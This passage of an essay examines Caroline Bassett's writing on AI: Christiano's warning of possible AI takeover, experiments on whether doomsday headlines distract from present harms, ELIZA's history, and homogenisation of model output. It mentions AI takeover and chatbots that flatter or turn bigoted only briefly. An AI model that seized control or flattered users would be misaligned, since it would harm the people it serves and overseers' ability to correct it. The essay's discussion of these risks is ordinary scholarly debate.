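Bassett's remark about future people doesn't apply to this warning, because the people in danger were in the hall. Her objection to teleology doesn't fit well either. Christiano spoke of the need to be able to slow or stop AI, and said the labs should stop their work on algorithms "right now". He would have no reason to say so if he thought the outcome was fixed. He also doesn't sound like a salesman. When he joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit in September 2026, he wrote that the industry, "including OpenAI", was not on track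 to reduce the risk to an acceptable level.

The question "for whom?" still partly applies to a takeover. A takeover might not kill everyone, and if it killed only some people, the poor would probably have the least protection. Even when everybody shares a risk, a few companies decide whether to take it, and their owners stand to gain most if it goes well. Bassett could make both points, but they are inferences from her general position.

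Neither point shows whether Christiano is right. Bassett could reasonably set that question aside in a chapter about novels, but people who have to decide what to do about a one-in-ten chance of takeover next year need to consider it.

### Do warnings distract from present harms?

Many critics say that talk of doomsday draws attention away from the harm AI does now. The editors of *Nature* made this complaint in 2023, as *Big bang, low bar* recounts. One of the experts quoted in *Expert views about missing AI narratives* suggested that this may happen because stories about superintelligence are vivid and easy to tell, which doesn't make superintelligence the greatest risk.

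In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the idea in three online experiments with 10,800 people. The first, in February 2024, included 3,000 Americans; the second, in May, included 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons; and the third, in June, included 4,800 Americans. Participants read five headlines with short opening texts about AI's existential risks, its immediate risks or its benefits, while a control group read none. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that tone would not affect the answers.

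Participants then rated what AI was capable of causing, how likely various outcomes were within ten years, and how large the impact would be. The table shows the estimated effect of reading the existential-risk headlines. The adjusted p-value measures how surprising a result would be if the headlines made no difference, corrected for the number of tests. Researchers usually look for a value below 0.05.

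| What participants rated | Study | Scale | Effect | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 2 | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
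| | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 2 | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing catastrophe. Only one result suggests that they distracted people, the fall of 0.42 in the second study, but it narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance and didn't recur in the larger third study. In the third study, participants in every group rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones, and about equally serious if they happened. That fits Bassett's view that most people didn't quite believe the warnings, at least in mid-2024.

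So doomsday headlines probably don't make ordinary readers take bias or job losses less seriously. But regulators with a fixed budget have to choose which risks to address, whereas participants in an experiment can rate every risk highly. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, notes that the experiments don't show what happens to funding, expertise and the attention of regulators. Bassett's remark was about the demands of people who want to develop protective technologies, so the experiments are only indirect evidence about it.

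There is less evidence about institutions. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) questions several steps in the distraction argument. For example, critics say that talk of existential risk increases hype and investment, but ChatGPT may have caused both the investment and the talk.

Experts don't seem fixated on extinction. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 specialists to pick the three areas of risk that worried them most for the years to 2030. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, chosen by 26.8 per cent, and the centralisation of power came second, chosen by 23.5 per cent. The concern about centralised power is very close to Bassett's question about who benefits.

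### Determinists on both sides

Several computer scientists have reached a similar conclusion. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor observed that utopian and dystopian writers both tend to treat AI as something like a separate species. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) add that many AI chief executives are technological determinists, who expect superintelligence to transform society by overcoming every obstacle. They write that some of the industry's strongest critics agree about AI's power and so concentrate on slowing it down.

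Kapoor and colleagues are just as critical of people who treat existing institutions as fixed. In medicine, for example, determinists expect AI to cure nearly all diseases quickly, and their opponents answer that clinical trials take years. Kapoor and colleagues accept this answer, then ask whether trials could be faster without losing what makes them useful. Bassett's criticism of teleology needs a similar step. She explains why an obstacle may deserve respect, but gives little help in deciding which obstacles to remove.

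Bassett would probably disagree with Kapoor and colleagues about driverless cars. They cite resistance to the cars as a case of people blocking progress, because the cars are safer than human drivers. Bassett might reply that safety addresses only one of the complaints.

Kapoor and colleagues also test what AI can do. They see a "growing chasm" between its performance on tasks with easily checked answers and on open-ended ones. In their first trials of open-ended AI research, expert reviewers firmly rejected the agents' papers. Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat the trials as the models improve. Bassett has no comparable way to tell when an industrial imaginary has become an accurate description. She needs one because who gains and who loses from AI depends partly on whether it works.

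## What Bassett says about machines that talk and write

Bassett has written an article and a book chapter about ELIZA, a chatbot that did much less than people thought. Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), built it in the mid-1960s so that people could type to a computer in ordinary English. He named it after the heroine of Bernard Shaw's *Pygmalion*, a flower seller who learns to pass as a duchess.

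### How ELIZA worked

ELIZA followed a script, which listed keywords and gave a few ready-made replies for each. If a user typed, "I am worried about my exams," the program found the phrase "I am", kept the words after it and changed "my" to "your". It then fitted them into a template to produce, "How long have you been worried about your exams?", without having any information about exams or worry. If it found no keyword, it printed something like "Please go on".

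The famous script, DOCTOR, imitated a therapist using Carl Rogers's method of drawing patients out by reflecting back what they said. Bassett explains in *Anti-Computing* that this suited a simple program because a patient may say almost anything, but the therapist can get by with a small range of replies. Constant questions also seem normal from a therapist, though they would seem evasive from anyone else.

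Weizenbaum never published ELIZA's original code. Berry (2023), in *The Limits of Computation*, says that he and an international team formed in 2021 found it in MIT's archives. *Reading ELIZA*, a study of the code, describes a family of programs that could take on different personas and let a programmer edit a script during a conversation. Marino, Weil and colleagues (2026), in *Conversations about conversational code*, report undocumented features and discrepancies with Weizenbaum's published accounts. Bassett's 2018 article predates the find, but this does little to weaken her argument because it is mostly about how people received the program.

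### Why Weizenbaum turned against his own field

Ordinary users treated ELIZA as a real therapist, and Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room while she typed to it. Some psychiatrists thought DOCTOR could become a nearly complete automatic form of therapy. Others thought the program was a general solution to the problem of getting computers to understand language. These reactions shocked Weizenbaum, who knew how easily users could make ELIZA produce nonsense.

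Berry recounts that Weizenbaum had already written about illusion in 1962, in an article called "How To Make a Computer Appear Intelligent", about a program that played five-in-a-row. He proposed to measure such a program's success by multiplying the percentage of observers it fooled by the time they took to catch on. He also explained how the trick worked, as he later did with ELIZA, and was dismayed to find that the explanation didn't dispel the illusion.

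In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), Weizenbaum attacked the assumption that human reason is the same as formal logic, and that a computer could therefore in principle do all of it. Bassett stresses that his case did not depend on machines failing. He expected them to get better at imitating people, up to a limit, but he thought people know some things only because they have bodies and because other people have treated them as human. He feared that anyone who forgot this would see political conflicts as failures of communication that better information could fix.

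In a 1972 passage that Berry quotes, Weizenbaum also warned that "no human is any longer responsible" for the machine's output, which leaves nobody with grounds to challenge it. Harvey Matusow had made much the same complaint about computer records. Weizenbaum accepted that computers might sometimes reach correct decisions in court cases or psychiatry, but still thought people ought not to let them make those decisions.

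ELIZA's success shows that fluent conversation is poor evidence of understanding, but not that no machine can understand anything. The comparison with today's models also has limits. A chatbot that finds a bug in a programmer's software has given real help, whether or not it understands anything. Weizenbaum's point about which decisions to hand over to machines holds up better, because it would apply even to a machine that was usually right.

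### The machine as therapist

Weizenbaum said he had made ELIZA a therapist for convenience. Bassett (2018), in *The computational therapeutic*, argues that the therapist role is what makes ELIZA most significant today. She sees it as a precursor of a "machinic therapeutic" condition, in which people live with machines that continually adjust human behavior. A phone app that praises its user for a week of early nights is a small example.

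She explains the idea through a quarrel between two psychologists. B. F. Skinner, the best-known behaviourist, denied that an inner self directs what people do. He wanted to change their surroundings to reward good behaviour, and called the result "automatic goodness". He thought a complex society could no longer leave good behaviour to individual freedom. This horrified Rogers, who wanted patients to understand themselves and make their own decisions, and thought that Skinner's methods turned them into objects. Bassett connects Skinner's approach with the modern "nudge", which steers people by changing the choices in front of them.

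ELIZA is an awkward example of this, as Bassett recognises. In *Anti-Computing*, she writes that Weizenbaum had programmed it to listen and reflect, not to modulate anyone's behaviour. It was made of code, but people told it stories about themselves. The psychologist Sherry Turkle had concluded that MIT students liked talking to ELIZA partly because they were unhappy with other people. Bassett suggests they may have been using it to develop their thinking. Neither interpretation comes with evidence that the students were better or worse off afterwards.

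ELIZA is therefore a better precedent for people's relationship with chatbots than for chatbots' steering of people. It showed that people would confide in a machine, even one that could do almost nothing with what they told it. CoRecursive's *The History and Mystery Of Eliza* contrasts ELIZA, which asked questions, with Alexa and Siri, which answer them. A chatbot that answers can also advise, flatter or discourage. Berry suspects that OpenAI chose the chat format for ChatGPT because it lets the system adopt personas, though he notes that the company hasn't fully explained the choice. Bassett's thesis fits such products better than it fits ELIZA.

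Her dates also raise a small problem. The article's abstract and the chapter both place ELIZA in the 1970s, but Berry dates it to the 1960s. Skinner published his main statement of "automatic goodness" in 1971, so the row over that book coincided more closely with Weizenbaum's change of heart than with ELIZA's launch. The disagreement between Skinner and Rogers was older, so most of the connection still holds.

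### A textbook from the future

In the autumn of 2020, a few months after OpenAI released GPT-3, Bassett and Anne Alexander ran four online sessions on machine-written text for researchers at Cambridge. The notice, Cambridge Digital Humanities' *Ghost fictions* (2020), invited people from the humanities, social sciences and technology to each carry out a small project, which required no programming. It mentioned that GPT-3 had written short stories and answered philosophical questions, but had trouble with "how many eyes does a horse have?" A further workshop in May 2021, open to the public, brought in Alan Blackwell, a professor of interdisciplinary design, and Jo Lindsay Walton, a researcher at Sussex.

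The four of them wrote *Ghosts, Robots, Automatic Writing*, a 42-page booklet subtitled *an AI Level Study Guide*, after the A-level exams that English pupils take at 18. They ask readers to imagine living in a future where automatic writing is on school and university syllabuses. The booklet is "a textbook for the future, and a textbook from the future". It contains a study guide, an exam paper, essays and an introduction to how the technology works.

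An exam paper is a clever form here because it presupposes a subject on which candidates can give better and worse answers. Readers of the booklet can set aside whether a machine can be an author and ask what would follow if schools had already decided, such as whether pupils would study the model, the person who typed the prompt, or the writers whose books went into the training text. Cambridge Digital Humanities (2021) used the booklet in a seminar that November, where participants practised close reading on machine-written text and discussed how labels such as "fact" and "fiction" affect how people receive it.

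A year before ChatGPT, this work treated machine writing as a cultural question whose outcome people could still influence. Its fiction can't show which future is likely, and its examples came from models whose output about horses was unreliable. In *The Construct Editor* (2022), a thought experiment about scholarly editing, Bassett thought that editing tools were turning into editing agents and predicted that human editors would probably work more closely with them and keep their jobs.

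### "Pure discourse"

In her September 2025 Academia Europaea interview, Bassett recalled chatbots that "became Nazis" and image systems that always made doctors male and nurses female. She said LLMs had enlarged some of these problems and added new ones. She attributes these problems partly to the skewed internet text she described to the Cambridge Alumni Magazine.

She then made the less familiar claim that language models "have no bodies to ground their assumptions – they are pure discourse". She argued that this is partly why they are "highly normative", meaning that they reinforce whatever people already treat as normal. Unlike a woman who has given birth, a model that encounters the claim that childbirth is always joyful can compare it only with other texts. Weizenbaum had made a similar argument about bodies half a century earlier.

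This explains why a model might not detect that a convention is false. It doesn't quite explain why models tend to produce conventional text, since a machine without a body could as easily produce eccentric text. Training explains the tendency more directly, because phrases that are common in the training text become the most likely output, and human raters tend to mark down the odd replies that remain. Many models now learn from images and sound as well as text, so "pure discourse" describes them less exactly than it once did, though this training still doesn't give them bodies.

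The training text is also more varied than "the internet" suggests. Roland and So (2026), in *Generative AI & Fictionality*, point out that popular training datasets have included large collections of novels since the first generation of GPT. Engineers commonly believe that the language of fiction is rich enough to cover much of social life. Novels include many cranks and rebels, so the models have material for unconventional answers, even if they seldom give them unprompted.

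Bassett thinks homogenisation, the narrowing of expression towards what is already common or canonical, has political consequences. It will probably make dominant ideas "more powerful and ubiquitous" and opposing ones less so. She doesn't think this is inevitable, but says the direction of funding makes it more likely. Artists, teachers, activists and students already use the tools differently. A tenants' group might have a chatbot turn 20 angry messages into a formal complaint. The prose would probably be bland, but the landlord would still have to answer it, so conventional writing can sometimes help an opposing idea spread.

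In a 2024 interview on the podcast AI and You, Bassett discussed a broader kind of narrowing. According to the host's summary, she argued that "technocratic rationality", a way of thinking that grows out of a technological culture and that AI speeds up, reduces the novelty people can experience in the world. The idea follows on from Weizenbaum: if people count only what a computer can process as reasonable, they will gradually stop looking for anything else. This claim is much harder to test than one about text, because nobody has a measure of how much novelty people used to experience.

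She also called AI's environmental impact an urgent problem. She returned to it in *Contagious Life* (Bassett, 2025), an essay on digital imitations of the dead, which says that anyone who considers the infrastructure will see that the promise of unlimited digital life is a fantasy. She gives no figures in either place. Any figures would need to cover total use as well as efficiency, because halving the energy per answer saves nothing if people ask for twice as many answers.

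### Are the models really so alike?

Good evidence supports the first part of Bassett's claim, that LLMs narrow expression. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang and colleagues (2025) collected 26,000 real requests to chatbots with no single right answer, such as requests for ideas or creative writing. In one demonstration, they asked 25 models to write a metaphor about time and took 50 answers from each, using settings that allow variety. The 1,250 answers fell into two main groups, a larger one that described time as a river and a smaller one that described it as a weaver.

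They also measured how similar the answers were for a sample of the requests. Software turned each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning and then compared the lists, with a score of 1 for a perfect match. Answers from different models to the same request scored between 0.71 and 0.82 on average, depending on the pair of models. Switching from one company's chatbot to another's may therefore give people little variety.

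People also often use river metaphors, so the two clusters don't show how much narrower the models are than human writers. The models also date from 2025 or earlier. But the agreement between rival companies' products is striking, and Bassett would expect it if firms train similar systems on similar text.

*AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha, 2025) describes an experiment in which 118 people in India and the United States wrote about subjects connected with their culture, with or without AI suggestions as they typed. The suggestions saved the Americans more effort than the Indians. They also moved the Indians towards Western styles of writing, changing both what they mentioned and how they described things.

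This is closer to Bassett's concern than the metaphors are, because it shows which group moved towards the other. It also gives reason to ask, as she does, who benefits, since the same tool helped one group more and made the other lose some of its own manner of writing. The experiment was small, though, and covered short tasks. Neither study measured what happens to political dissent, so her prediction that opposing ideas will lose influence is plausible but untested.

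A different objection is that human writing was never as original as critics of AI imply. *Provenance Anxiety* (2025) argues that scholars have always worked largely by recombining what they have read, and that LLMs merely make this visible. This is a fair reply to anyone who condemns a model for recombining, but a weaker reply to Bassett, because a thousand scholars who each recombine a different set of books will produce more variety than a thousand who consult the same few models.

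### Writing that "breaks something"

Bassett hopes machines will produce non-human writing that is profoundly new and "breaks something", rather than write like great human authors. An AI that wrote Shakespeare "would be deadly", she told the Cambridge Alumni Magazine. This is consistent with her complaint about homogenisation, because she criticises what companies have made of the technology and hopes that somebody will make something else of it. *Artificial Fiction* (2026) similarly imagines new genres that machines might bring to literature.

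In *Contagious Life* Bassett is more cautious about the non-human part. The philosopher Beatrice Fazi looks for an "alien aesthetics" in computation itself. Like Fazi, Bassett dislikes judging machines by human standards, and she objects to using the Turing test, which checks whether a machine can pass for a person, to judge whether it can make something new. But she proposes an aesthetic that "has to be both human and machinic", rather than looking for novelty in the machine alone.

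Her examples are deadbots, which are programs that imitate dead people, and services that animate old photographs. She considered submitting a portrait of her great-uncle Noel, who died at the Somme at 22, but couldn't bring herself to. She sent in a picture of an unknown cricketer from the family instead, and in the animation he gave "a slow sardonic smile". The process seemed dishonest and faintly coercive to her.

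The problem of novelty is unusually clear in deadbots, which imitate dead people. A bot that only repeated the person's recorded words would be an archive, so its makers want it to respond to new questions while staying recognisable as that person. "What would be the point of an ancestor who changed their mind", Bassett asks. Companies face a milder version of this problem with ordinary chatbots, since they want new sentences but few surprises.

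By April 2026 she was asking whether machines could generate literature "anew" or only simulate it. HKU's *Professor Caroline Bassett Public Lecture & Reading Group* (2026) announced her Hong Kong lecture, "The End of Literature?", in which she would treat creativity as a process and not as a single moment or work. The abstract mentions fears of a "text-apocalypse" in which bots write to bots. Matthew Kirschenbaum had described a similar "Textpocalypse" in a 2023 essay in *The Atlantic*, which The Scholarly Kitchen's *Textpocalypse* (2023) discusses. If creativity is a process, a novelist who rejects 40 machine drafts and rewrites the next one may have made something new, even if every draft was ordinary. It also becomes harder to say what the machine contributed.

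### What a new proof can settle

Mathematics offers a clearer case of machine novelty. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. The conjecture implies that, for many optimisation problems, no efficient algorithm can do even slightly better than the standard approximate methods, unless a whole class of famously hard problems turns out to be easy. Scott Aaronson reported that month in "The Mathocalypse" that Dana Moshkovitz, a theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof contained a completely new construction.

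This rules out the strong view that AI can only reproduce what is already in its training text. Bassett made a weaker claim, that AI has a tendency to reproduce the canonical. A system can have that tendency in most of its answers and still find something no one had thought of when it uses a great deal of computing on a hard problem.

OpenAI also supplied a version of the proof for Lean, a program that checks each logical step, so a strange argument could succeed regardless of anyone's taste. Developers can use such checks to let a system try many odd ideas and keep the few that work. Bassett wants people to stop measuring machine writing by human standards, but literature has no equivalent of Lean. Somebody has to read a peculiar novel and decide whether it breaks with convention successfully or simply fails, and readers have often been slow to recognise new forms even when humans wrote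 them.

Even a brilliant machine-written novel would not answer the complaint about homogenisation, which concerns the millions of letters, essays and speeches that people write with the same few systems. A proof has to succeed only once for everyone to be able to use it. The experiment with Indian and American writers is therefore better evidence about everyday writing than any theorem could be.
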